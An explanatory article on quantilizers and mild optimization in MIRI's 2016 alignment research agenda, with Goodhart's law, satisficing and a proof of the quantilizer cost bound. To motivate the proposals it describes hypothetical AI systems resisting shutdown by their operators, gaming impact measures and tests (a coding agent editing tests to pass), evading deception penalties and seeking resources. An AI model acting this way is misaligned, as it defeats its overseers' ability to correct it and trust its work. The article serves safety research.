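# Quantilizers and mild optimization in MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda

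## Why maximizing an imperfect objective is risky

Mild optimization is the AI safety problem of building a system that achieves a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists it among eight open problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their operators intend. Taylor had proposed the quantilizer as a partial answer in 2015. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random among the better actions in a trusted distribution instead of taking the single best one.

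Quantilizers and mild optimization both start from a criticism of the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent takes the best action by some measure. For an AI system, people have to supply that measure, and they will leave things out of it.

### Utility functions and maximizers

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so the theory weighs the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For an action *a* and outcomes *o*:

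EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

This sum is the action's expected utility. An expected utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Decision theorists treat this rule as the standard way to handle risk, as the essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* explains, and AI researchers often use the maximizer as their model of an ideal agent.

In the abstract of her quantilizer paper, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* announcement, Taylor gives the example of an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market, whose utility function has no term for whether it accidentally causes a crash. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary trading offers a 90% chance of earning $1 million and a 10% chance of earning nothing, for an expected gain of $0.9 million. A second plan is to bet on falling prices and then sell so aggressively that the market panics. It offers a 60%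 chance of earning $5 million and a 40% chance of losing $1 million, for an expected gain of $2.6 million. The maximizer has no wish to hurt anyone, but it takes the second plan because the expected gain is higher and its utility function doesn't count the harm from a crash.

The money-counting function in this example is a proxy utility, meaning that it only approximates what the designers want. They wanted profit within a working market but specified only profit. Financial regulators have also raised this concern. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a Bank of England speech on AI and financial stability, Hall illustrated a badly specified objective with an AI system that runs a paperclip factory.

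Optimizing a proxy can go wrong even when the optimizer is not a rational agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) complained that studies of very capable AI keep assuming a mind inside a rational, utility-directed agent, an abstraction first developed as an idealized model of human decision makers. That is a fair criticism of many scenarios, but much simpler systems can also exploit a proxy. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) recounts an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds and selects candidate designs) to produce an oscillator circuit. The winning design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The algorithm found this design without beliefs or plans, by searching a large space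 for high-scoring candidates that the experimenters had not thought to exclude.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can work well for years before it fails. Almost no trade that a human trader makes will crash the market, so the designers could test their utility function against the whole record of past trades and find no conflict between profit and stability. But that agreement holds only over the range of trades that people make, and a maximizer also searches outside that range for the highest score.

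Taylor and colleagues quote Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on why the highest-scoring outcome is so often bad. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, an optimizer will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", because sacrificing them carries no penalty and can raise the score slightly. For the trading agent, market stability is one of these unconstrained variables.

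The general principle is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people lean on them for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from MIRI, follow earlier work in separating four mechanisms behind it:

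- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is an imperfect predictor. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team somewhat worse than the heights suggest.
- In causal Goodhart, the proxy goes along with the goal but does not produce it. Carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
- In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches options so unusual that the correlation no longer holds there.
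- In adversarial Goodhart, some other agent manipulates the proxy.

Extremal Goodhart matters most for mild optimization, and it is hard to detect in advance. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the proxy may never visibly break down under weak optimization. A stronger optimizer then enters a region where things behave very differently, so testing a weak system doesn't show a designer how it will behave once scaled up.

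The risk of maximizing a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes M for the proxy, G for the true goal and ξ for the gap between them, so that G = M + ξ. It models optimization by keeping only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold *m* and tracking their average true value, E[G | M > *m*], as *m* rises. If the proxy stays informative at every threshold, the true value rises to its maximum and there is no Goodhart problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two worse cases. Further optimization of the proxy is useless for the goal under the weak form of the law and actively harmful under the strong form.

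They proved that the result depends on the tail of the gap between score and real worth, meaning how often very large errors occur compared with small ones. Suppose a million plans are scored, and their real worth varies within a narrow range. The top plan is probably a good one if the errors are always small, but if a few errors are enormous, the top plan is almost certainly one of those few, and its score is almost no evidence of its worth. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, as the tail of the error grows heavier relative to that of the goal, the correlation between score and real worth among top-scoring options first fades to nothing and then turns negative.

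Maximizing a proxy is not always a mistake. To tell when it is, though, designers would need to know the tail of their own errors, which consists of rare cases that an ordinary sample will mostly miss.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses geometry to explain the same shift, in which optimizing a proxy first helps and then harms. In reinforcement learning, a system uses rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for how to act in each situation. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each situation, then every policy is a point in a solid with flat faces, and every reward function is a direction through that solid. Suppose the directions of the proxy reward and the true reward are less than a right angle apart. Moving in the proxy's direction then raises both rewards at first. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and must turn to follow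 it. The new direction still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward, and each further face brings the same risk. The early gains in true reward are part of what makes the later losses hard to anticipate.

This risk grows as systems become more capable. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to play a video game from its score. A weak learner has to play more or less as its programmers intended, but a stronger one may find a glitch that yields a huge score. It would then exploit the glitch and ignore the rest of the game, which makes it a worse player by the programmers' standard. *AIs as Modern Genies*, on Schneier on Security, gives a present-day example in which a coding agent told to make software pass its tests might edit the tests to remove the failures.

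### Satisficing and its first flaw

If the danger comes from pushing an objective to its extreme, an obvious remedy is to stop short of it. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", for accepting the first option found that meets a set threshold, even if a better one exists. Simon wanted to explain how people decide when they cannot work out the best option. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested satisficing as a safeguard for machines that might come close to working it out.

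Bostrom saw that putting the threshold in the goal fails, though it is many people's first idea. An example is asking for ten paperclips instead of as many as possible. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of his chapter on the subject, explains that an agent that has apparently made its ten paperclips can always do slightly better by becoming more certain that there really are ten.

The page *Task (AI goal)* on Arbital, a wiki where Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and others wrote about alignment, illustrates this with the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. Capping utility at 1 does not limit the effort a maximizer will make, because a sensible reasoner never assigns a probability of exactly 1 to a matter of fact. Its cameras or memory might be faulty. If the cauldron looks full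 and the probability that it is full is 0.99, another bucket might raise that to 0.991, and another to 0.9911. A maximizer pursues every such gain, however small, so it keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

The threshold can instead apply to the plan, so that the broomstick may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Filling the cauldron once and stopping is then enough, and the broomstick doesn't have to keep looking for better plans. This is an improvement, but according to Arbital, flooding the workshop would also meet the threshold.

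Taylor and colleagues give a sharper version of this problem, in which a clever system must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips and may accept any strategy with a 99.9% chance of success. It could run a factory until the count is comfortably past the target. It could also make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would very probably exceed the target. A satisficing rule accepts both strategies and doesn't rank them, so the outcome depends on which one the system considers first. The outcome is fine if the system considers easy strategies before extreme ones, but the rule doesn't guarantee that order. An extreme plan might well come up early, because it is short to state and leaves a wide margin for mishaps.

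Bostrom acknowledged the flaw. An upper limit on the number of paperclips would block this plan, but not one that makes the right number and then builds a planet's worth of machinery to count them. The threshold sets a minimum for success but does not limit effort or side effects. A satisficer might also meet the threshold by building a maximizer, a possibility that commenters on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* debated.

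### MIRI before 2016

MIRI had been thinking about such agents for some time. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until after its 2012 Singularity Summit, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *Ask MIRI Anything AMA* (2016), it described itself as doing basic research on technical questions about smarter-than-human AI. It was small, but MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) records that it doubled its core research team in 2015.

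MIRI's programme was the agent foundations agenda that Soares and Fallenstein set out in 2014. The largest part concerned highly reliable agent design, which meant working out how to build a system that dependably pursues any goal at all. Its abstract topics included how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than it is. Soares and Fallenstein defended this abstract work with the history of chess. Nobody can search the full tree of possible games, but later programmers could understand from Claude Shannon's description of chess in terms of such trees what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable theory of intelligent agents before anyone built a dangerous agent.

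The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite what it called strong reservations about the research, after a review of five results, all from this agenda.

The rest of the agenda dealt with two problems that carried over into the 2016 list. One was value specification, the problem of stating the right goal. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system built to cure cancer that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. Its designers meant "without doing anything bad", but understanding that phrase requires a great deal of shared human knowledge. Greater intelligence would not solve the problem, because a system can understand an intention without adopting it. Similarly, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

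Error tolerance is the problem of staying safe when the goal is wrong. It included corrigibility, the property of an agent that lets its programmers correct it or shut it down, and the search for agents with a low impact on the world. The proxy problem also arises here. Soares and Fallenstein expected a simple penalty for deception to fail, since an agent could find behaviour that deceives its programmers but falls outside the technical definition of "deception".

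Mild optimization is mainly an approach to error tolerance. It assumes that the proxy contains mistakes and tries to limit the damage they do.

### Task AI

By early 2016 MIRI was becoming more interested in AI with limited goals. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, reported that MIRI and related organizations had recently become more interested in sponsoring work on task-based AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's). When MIRI announced its new machine learning programme that year, it described much of the work as an effort to understand "task AI", which carries out instructed tasks of limited scope and satisfices instead of maximizing. Task AI differs from what Bostrom called a sovereign, an AI that tries to optimize the world at large over the long term.

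Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives three reasons to expect a task AI to be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during a job. It needs only as much power as the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. And its designers have to explain what a safe cancer cure is, which is hard but probably easier than explaining everything people value. The page estimates that these advantages reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that a machine that obeys orders will constantly tempt whoever gives them.

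In the discussion attached to the page, Paul Christiano, who had inspired several of the ideas in the 2016 agenda, doubted that the saving was real. He argued that a machine which consults people on every longer-term decision would quickly become impractical. He thought a system that predicts what its users would say could be about as safe, because its mistakes about them would mostly be harmless. Yudkowsky replied that an instruction to avoid unnecessary side effects is probably much easier to teach than a full and accurate prediction of what people want. The disagreement depends on how well machines can learn to predict human wishes, and they did not settle it there.

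Calling a machine a task AI does not make its effort proportionate to its task. Arbital lists mild optimization among the problems that anyone building a task AI would still have to solve. Its example is an AI that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints one car pink and leaves the rest of the universe alone.

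## Mild optimization as an open problem in the 2016 agenda

MIRI's interest in task AI became a research programme in the spring of 2016. On 4 May MIRI announced that half of its team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time on a new agenda for at least a year. The new agenda focused on the narrower case in which people build AGI with techniques much like the machine learning of the time, whereas the older agent foundations agenda made no assumption about when advanced AI would arrive or how it would work.

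Taylor stated the assumptions behind this question in a talk that MIRI later published. She assumed that future systems would resemble more powerful versions of existing ones, that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades, and that building a task-directed AGI was a good idea. She wasn't confident that all of this was true, but she thought it plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

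*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* followed on 27 July, with Yudkowsky joining the three of them as an author. MIRI planned to split its research time about equally between the new agenda and the old one. In a strategy update that August, MIRI named Taylor as the programme's leader and listed Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey among the people working on it. MIRI forecast modest progress by the end of the year but made no prediction about breakthroughs because the programme was so new. In September MIRI (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy's $500,000, its largest grant so far, would pay for work on both agendas. Taylor and colleagues republished the paper in 2020 as a chapter in S. Matthew Liao's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

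### The eight problems

Taylor and colleagues list these open problems:

1. **Inductive ambiguity identification:** getting a system to notice when its training data leave the right answer open, and to ask.
2. **Robust human imitation:** training a system to imitate people who are doing difficult tasks.
3. **Informed oversight:** training a system to act in ways that its overseers can assess accurately.
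4. **Generalizable environmental goals:** giving a system goals about the world instead of goals about its sensor readings.
5. **Conservative concepts:** teaching a system concepts that leave out bizarre edge cases.
6. **Impact measures:** finding penalties that lead a system to reach its goal with few side effects.
7. **Mild optimization:** building a system that pursues its goal without trying too hard.
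8. **Averting instrumental incentives:** building a system that has no default reason to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

Ambiguity identification, human imitation and informed oversight all keep people involved in a system's decisions, which somewhat limits what it can do alone. The other five problems, including mild optimization, concern situations where people can't supervise every step. MIRI hoped that combining several solutions would justify much more confidence in a system than using only one. Working on all eight problems was also a hedge in case some had no practical solution.

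When MIRI compared its new agenda with its 2014 agenda and with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", it found no counterpart to mild optimization in either. Google Brain researchers and others had just published "Concrete Problems", which concentrated on problems that people could study in existing systems. Several other topics in the new agenda did match. Impact measures, for instance, roughly corresponded to "avoiding negative side effects" in "Concrete Problems".

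Taylor and colleagues required solutions to all eight problems to keep working on systems far more capable than any that existed, so a solution couldn't depend on a system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. That standard is particularly hard to meet for mild optimization, because when a system doesn't go to extremes, it's usually because it lacks the knowledge or ability to do so.

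### From limited effort to sufficient effort

In the May announcement, mild optimization was a backstop for impact measures. An impact measure penalizes a system for changing the world in ways its task doesn't require, but its designers might leave out something important. MIRI wanted some way to tell the system "don't try too hard" in case that happened. It reasoned that large impacts are more likely to come from large efforts, though it conceded that this isn't always true. Weak AI systems seldom cause large side effects, and a highly capable system might be safe in a similar way if it applied less "effort".

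The plan depended on defining "effort" in a way that a program could measure. MIRI thought that, given a satisfactory definition, designers could either set an absolute limit on the system's total effort or have the system use only as much effort as it needs to achieve its objective with reasonably high probability.

These rules can give very different results. Suppose designers set an absolute limit of 100 units of effort. On a task that needs 10 units, the system would have 90 left to spend on needless extremes, and it could not complete a task that needs 200. A limit that depends on the task avoids both failures, but then somebody, or the system itself, has to work out how much effort the task needs.

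By July the agenda had settled on the limit that depends on the task. Taylor and colleagues define mild optimization as the problem of designing systems that stop once they have achieved the goal pretty well. Such a system would use enough resources to succeed with fairly high probability, but would not use more to look for the best possible expected score. Its plans would be clever enough without being "maximally clever". Mild optimization had also become a problem in its own right, meant to cover more than faulty impact measures. The definition is still informal because nobody had said precisely what "pretty well" or "clever enough" means for a machine, and working that out is the research problem.

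In March, Yudkowsky had asked for a description of mild optimization in his list of open problems for task AI. He wanted it to capture the idea of not hunting for every loophole in a definition of low impact. He also wanted a mild system to disapprove of building other agents that optimize harder than it does. Otherwise, a system could do very little itself but build a machine that takes extreme measures. The July definition does not include this condition, but the same worry appears in the paper's research directions.

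### Three cases of trying too hard

Taylor and colleagues motivate the definition with three cases. In the simplest, somebody tells a system to make paperclips, and it uses every resource and trick it can find to make as many as physically possible. The instruction included no limit, so the designers could at least have foreseen this.

In another case, a system is told to make only 1,000 paperclips. It makes them, then uses all its resources to confirm the count and check its sensors for faults. As with the sorcerer's cauldron, the quantity is limited, but the system can still maximize its probability of success.

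The remaining case adds an impact measure, which penalizes the system for side effects. The system then uses every resource it has to keep bystanders, as discreetly as possible, from noticing it as it goes about its daily tasks. This case is the most instructive because the designers took a precaution and the system maximizes that too. Bystanders who never notice the system presumably count as unaffected under the measure, but putting all its ingenuity into escaping notice is hardly what anyone meant by "low impact".

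MIRI reproduces a more domestic example from Taylor's talk, in which a robot has the goal of getting a sandwich into a room. If it just walks over and makes one, it has a 99.9% chance of success. Part of the remaining risk is that a person might step in and switch the robot off. A policy that makes such interventions less likely might raise the chance of success to 99.9999%. A maximizer would choose that policy even though the gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and it would then be working against its own operators.

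The robot aims for a real sandwich and not for tampering with a reward signal, so its goal doesn't have the kind of flaw engineers usually worry about. Taylor suggested building a system that accepts 99.9% and stops searching for better policies once it has found one that good. This is close to satisficing and shares its weakness.

A modest goal for the whole system may also fail to make its parts modest. In a talk at Google, Soares (2017), then MIRI's executive director, said that a large system with a limited overall task may contain subprocesses that maximize other things, such as memory efficiency. If the designers can't tell whether any of these subprocesses is a resourceful, open-ended optimizer, it may not matter that the overall goal is safe.

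### Neighbouring ideas

Many AI systems are already mild optimizers because they aren't capable of anything else. Taylor and colleagues warn that this gets harder to rely on as systems improve. In their opening example, a system plans a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. It might propose renting computers to search efficiently through possible remedies, or robotic laboratories that multiply and run experiments very quickly, with a large negative effect on the biosphere. A system too weak to think of the laboratories may well also be too weak to find the cure. Designers want a system that could carry out either plan but settles for the harmless one.

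Making a system weak only in the dangerous areas is hard. Yudkowsky points out in *Limited AGI* that a general intelligence doesn't have separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't simply set its ability in each to a different level. He suggests viewing research on mild optimization as a search for a very general kind of limitation.

The best chess programs are vastly superior to human players, so game designers may restrict how far ahead a program searches to keep the game enjoyable. Taylor and colleagues see this as a response to a goal that is difficult to specify, which is to challenge the human player, but not too much. The comparison is limited because the designers want the weaker chess that a shallower search produces, while somebody who asks for a cure for Parkinson's disease wants one that works.

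Early stopping resembles mild optimization more closely. A model trained for too long may overfit, meaning that it fits the quirks of its training data and does worse on new data. Engineers can avoid this by halting training early, which Taylor and colleagues describe as ad hoc mild optimization. Overfitting is also a small case of Goodhart's law, since accuracy on the training data is a proxy for accuracy in general. Engineers can test for overfitting with data they have held back, but they have no comparable data on the true outcomes of a plan that nobody has ever tried. Early stopping also limits only training, so a model whose training ended early could still search for extreme plans once it is in use.

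Low impact is the idea most easily confused with mild optimization. In MIRI's distinction, mild optimization limits the resources a system puts into a decision, while an impact measure limits how much change the system decides to cause. An example in the agenda paper shows why the difference matters. One proposed impact measure penalizes the difference between the future the system predicts if it acts and the future it predicts if it follows a default policy, such as doing nothing. Suppose a system under this penalty has to build a house for its operator. Living there will affect the operator's life, career and local economy for years, and all of this counts as impact. Taylor and colleagues note that the system might get a lower impact score by building the house and then preventing the operator from entering it.

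A mild optimizer would be less likely to arrive at this plan, because an ordinary house with an ordinary impact score would be good enough. But low effort doesn't guarantee low impact. Opening a dam's gates takes little thought or work and can flood a valley. An impact measure might rule out that plan even though a limit on effort would not.

Conservative concepts concern what counts as achieving the goal. In the paper's example, designers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to make screwdrivers. A tiny screwdriver might fit the concept the system learned and might be cheaper to make than a normal one. A conservative concept would exclude it but still include screwdrivers beyond the original 10,000. Mild optimization does not help with this problem and could make it worse, because the tiny screwdriver takes less effort to make. Conversely, a conservative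 concept would not stop a system from turning all the steel it can reach into normal screwdrivers.

In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, MIRI's written version of his talk, Soares matched these ideas to what a person has in mind when asking for a full cauldron. Mild optimization corresponds to "don't try too hard," conservatism to avoiding absurd strategies, and impact measures to avoiding large unanticipated consequences.

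### The missing measure of optimization

Regularization, a standard tool in machine learning, adds a penalty to the training objective, often for complexity, so that training favors a simpler model even if it fits the data slightly less well. Researchers had already used it in reinforcement learning to get less extreme policies, which are more likely to generalize. A penalty for optimizing too hard seems a natural next step.

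According to Taylor and colleagues, the obstacle was that nobody knew how to measure how hard a system is optimizing. By contrast, engineers can penalize a model's complexity because they can measure it, for example by the size of the model's weights.

Some existing metrics came close to measuring what mild optimization requires. Universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, scores an agent by how well it performs across a vast range of possible environments. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions have over what it will later observe. Both metrics describe what an agent is able to do, but mild optimization needs a measure of how much of that ability goes into a particular job, since a brilliant system can solve an easy problem in an easy way. As far as Taylor and colleagues knew, no one had yet tried to regularize a system against excessive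 optimization with these or any other metrics.

Computing time is a flawed measure of how hard a system is optimizing because it would count against a system that double-checks whether its plan is safe. It would also miss a very short computation that starts a second, more powerful machine.

Part of the difficulty is defining optimization. *Defining optimization*, which describes a research programme in agent foundations, states that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, though people tend to feel that they know one when they see it. Even a good definition might not help in practice, because it might not give anyone a way to check whether a real machine is an optimizer. The programme therefore also looks for workable tests.

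Even if researchers found a measure of effort and turned it into a penalty, the system would still be a maximizer. It would select plans that register as low effort, much as the system with the impact measure acted to keep bystanders from noticing it. Either the measure would have to withstand that pressure, or the system would have to reduce its own effort score mildly, which is the original problem.

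### Proposed research

Taylor and colleagues called mild optimization "a wide-open field of study" and suggested several ways to begin studying it. One was to look for a regularizer that penalizes a system for displaying high intelligence, as measured by some intelligence metric. The penalty should lead the system to achieve its goal quickly and with few wasted resources. They did not want a penalty that simply makes the system behave less intelligently. A less intelligent system may do the task badly, take longer and use more resources. The penalty therefore has to apply to intelligence beyond what the task requires, which existing metrics don't distinguish from the intelligence the task needs.

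The most concrete suggestion from Taylor and colleagues was an experiment using a series of environments similar to classic Atari games, with glitches that a particularly clever sequence of actions could exploit. Researchers would try different methods of designing players and see which ones get high scores without using the glitches. A player might leave a glitch alone because it optimizes mildly or because it never found the glitch. Only mildness would count by the agenda's standard, so a fair test needs players that are capable of finding the glitches. Taylor and colleagues also wanted methods that are likely to generalize. Forbidding each known glitch would stop players from using those glitches in the test, but it wouldn't protect against a glitch that the researchers had missed.

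"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" predicts that progress on averting instrumental incentives, another of its eight problems, would greatly simplify mild optimization. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its own abilities, because these help it achieve that goal. Such incentives defeat the plan of keeping a system mild by keeping it weak. Designers might give a system just enough computing power for a decent result, but it could then modify itself or move some of its computation to other machines, and begin to maximize.

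If designers could remove those incentives, the system's capabilities would stay where they had set them. They could tune the system to be capable of only good-enough results, without worrying that it would gather more resources. Limited capability, which is an unreliable safeguard while systems keep improving, would then become a usable form of mild optimization.

However, that other problem was just as open. Researchers had designs that dealt with single incentives, such as the incentive to interfere with a shutdown button, but Taylor and colleagues judged that these had major shortcomings. Another approach leaves the system uncertain about its goal, so that it treats its operators carefully because only they know what the goal is. But the dangerous incentives return as soon as the system becomes confident of something false. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that concludes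 people value only the sensation of pleasure. It might gather as many resources as it could to put as many people as possible on opiates.

The remaining suggestion was to extend quantilization, which Taylor had proposed the year before, to settings where designers find it hard to specify the distribution of actions that a quantilizer samples from. The designers choose how selective the system may be among those actions, so they do not need a measure of effort. This choice is precise enough to support a mathematical guarantee.

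## How a quantilizer works and what it guarantees

Taylor published the mathematics of quantilizers over about four months. GreaterWrong's index *Quantilization* lists a forum post by her on quantilizers and cost from 28 September 2015, and another on quantilizers and Goodhart's law from 9 January 2016. MIRI announced the full paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", in November 2015. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) lists it in *AI, Ethics, and Society* among the papers of a workshop it ran. The workshop took place in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016, according to dblp's *AAAI Workshop* (2016).

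The main result is a limit on harm that designers can prove without knowing what the harm is.

### The definition

A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ, a proxy utility function and a number *q* between 0 and 1. γ gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. Finding a trustworthy γ is a separate hard problem, but the definition assumes the designers have one.

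The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected proxy utility. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until they make up a fraction *q* of γ's total probability. It then picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to γ. Dividing each kept action's probability under γ by *q* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a school asks an AI system to raise money, and the proxy utility is the number of dollars raised. The system has five plans to choose from, and γ is how often the school's staff would choose each plan. With invented figures, quantilizers with different values of *q* would pick the plans with these probabilities:

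| Plan | Expected money | *q* = 1 (same as γ) | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell families' personal data | $50,000 | 2% | 4% | 10% | 100% |
| Hold an auction | $5,000 | 8% | 16% | 40% | 0% |
| Write to local businesses | $3,000 | 20% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Run a raffle | $1,000 | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Hold a bake sale | $500 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average raised | | $2,500 | $4,400 | $8,500 | $50,000 |

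For *q* = 0.2, the data sale and the auction together use 10 of the 20 percentage points. Writing to businesses has a probability of 20% under γ, but only 10 points are left, so the quantilizer keeps half of that probability. Dividing 2%, 8% and 10% by 0.2 gives the probabilities in the table.

The "top 20%" here is a share of γ's probability and doesn't depend on how many plans there are or how close their scores are. A rule that kept every plan scoring within 20% of the best would keep only the data sale.

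A reader of *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers on the forum LessWrong, worried that a superintelligent system could get around the rule by inventing thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous plan until they filled the top of the ranking. Another commenter replied that the system can only choose among actions drawn from the trusted distribution. If the staff would sell the data 2% of the time, the probabilities of a thousand versions of the sale would still add up to 2%.

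In symbols, let *t* be the score at which the cut falls. It is the lowest score for which the actions scoring higher have a total probability of at most *q* under γ. The probability Q(*a*) that the quantilizer picks action *a* is then:

- Q(*a*) = γ(*a*) / *q* if EU(*a*) > *t*
- Q(*a*) = 0 if EU(*a*) < *t*
- Q(*a*) = somewhere from 0 to γ(*a*) / *q* if EU(*a*) = *t*, so that the total comes to 1

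Several actions may tie at the cutoff. Taylor's paper and Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) put tied actions in an arbitrary order. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula that needs no ordering and divides the remaining probability among the tied actions in proportion to γ. The guarantees hold with both methods.

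With *q* = 1, the quantilizer imitates γ. As *q* falls, it chooses among fewer actions until only the best is left. In the school's case this happens at *q* = 0.02, which is the data sale's probability under γ. Even then, a quantilizer differs slightly from an ordinary maximizer, because it takes the best action among those with nonzero probability under γ. If the staff would never rob a bank, the quantilizer won't either, whatever the value of *q*.

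MIRI describes a quantilizer with a human γ as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The utility function makes it more useful than a digital copy of a person would be, and γ keeps it close to what people do. If people would almost never choose the extreme plan, the quantilizer will seldom choose it either, unless *q* is tiny. MIRI also presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, but unlike a simple satisficer's choice, a quantilizer's doesn't depend on the order in which it considers plans.

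A quantilizer doesn't have to list every possible action. One commenter on *Explained Simply* suggests training a model to imitate people and sampling from it to estimate the cutoff. The system then keeps drawing samples until one scores above the cutoff. With *q* = 0.01, that takes an average of about a hundred draws per action, so very small values of *q* require a lot of computation.

### The cost bound

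Dollars raised don't reflect what is wrong with selling the families' data. Taylor uses a cost function *c* to represent whatever the proxy leaves out. It assigns each action a harm of zero or more. The designers don't know this function. In one definition she suggests, an action's cost is how much worse it is than doing nothing, judged by the designers' true utility function, or zero if it isn't worse.

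Write E_γ[*c*] for the expected cost of an action drawn from γ, and E_Q[*c*] for the expected cost of an action that the quantilizer picks. By definition, the quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under γ. It multiplies the probability of an action above the cut by exactly 1/*q*, that of an action at the cut by at most 1/*q*, and that of a discarded action by zero. Therefore:

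E_Q[*c*] = Σ Q(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (γ(*a*) / *q*) × *c*(*a*) = E_γ[*c*] / *q*

The middle step replaces each Q(*a*) with a number at least as large, which can't reduce the sum because no cost is negative. The proof works for any non-negative cost function. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

Suppose a system has 1,000 plans, all equally likely under γ. The plan ranked first by proxy utility has a hidden cost of 10,000, and the other 999 have a cost of zero.

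| Rule | Plans kept | Chance of the costly plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from γ | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 100% | 10,000 |

Both quantilizers reach the maximum expected cost the bound allows because all the harm in the example comes from a plan near the top of the ranking. If the costly plan ranked 50th, the 0.1-quantilizer would still have an expected cost of 100, but the 0.01-quantilizer would discard the plan and have an expected cost of zero. If it ranked 500th, both would discard it and be safer than γ. If every plan had a hidden cost of 10, each of these rules would have an expected cost of 10. A quantilizer does worse than γ only to the extent that harm is concentrated in high-scoring plans, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes.

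The bound is most useful against plans that people would hardly ever consider. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that finds it can reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. A maximizer will adopt this plan if it scores highest. If γ gives the plan a probability of one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer will pick it with a probability of at most one in 10,000, however high it scores.

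### Why no other rule does better

Other rules also satisfy the cost bound, such as drawing from γ and ignoring the proxy. Taylor proved that the *q*-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility of all the rules that satisfy the bound for every non-negative cost function.

Her proof begins by turning a condition on infinitely many cost functions into a simple limit on each action. Take any rule that satisfies the bound, and let R(*a*) be the probability that it picks action *a*. Now choose one action, *b*, and consider a cost function that charges 1/γ(*b*) for *b* and nothing for any other action. The expected cost under γ is γ(*b*) × 1/γ(*b*), which is 1. Under the rule it is R(*b*)/γ(*b*). The bound therefore requires that

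R(*b*) / γ(*b*) ≤ 1/*q*, which means that R(*b*) ≤ γ(*b*) / *q*

The same argument applies to every action, so the rule can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under γ. If γ gives *b* zero probability, a cost function can assign any cost to *b* and still have zero expected cost under γ, so the rule must never take *b*.

The proof of the cost bound already showed the converse, that any rule with this cap on each action satisfies the bound, so the cap and the bound are equivalent.

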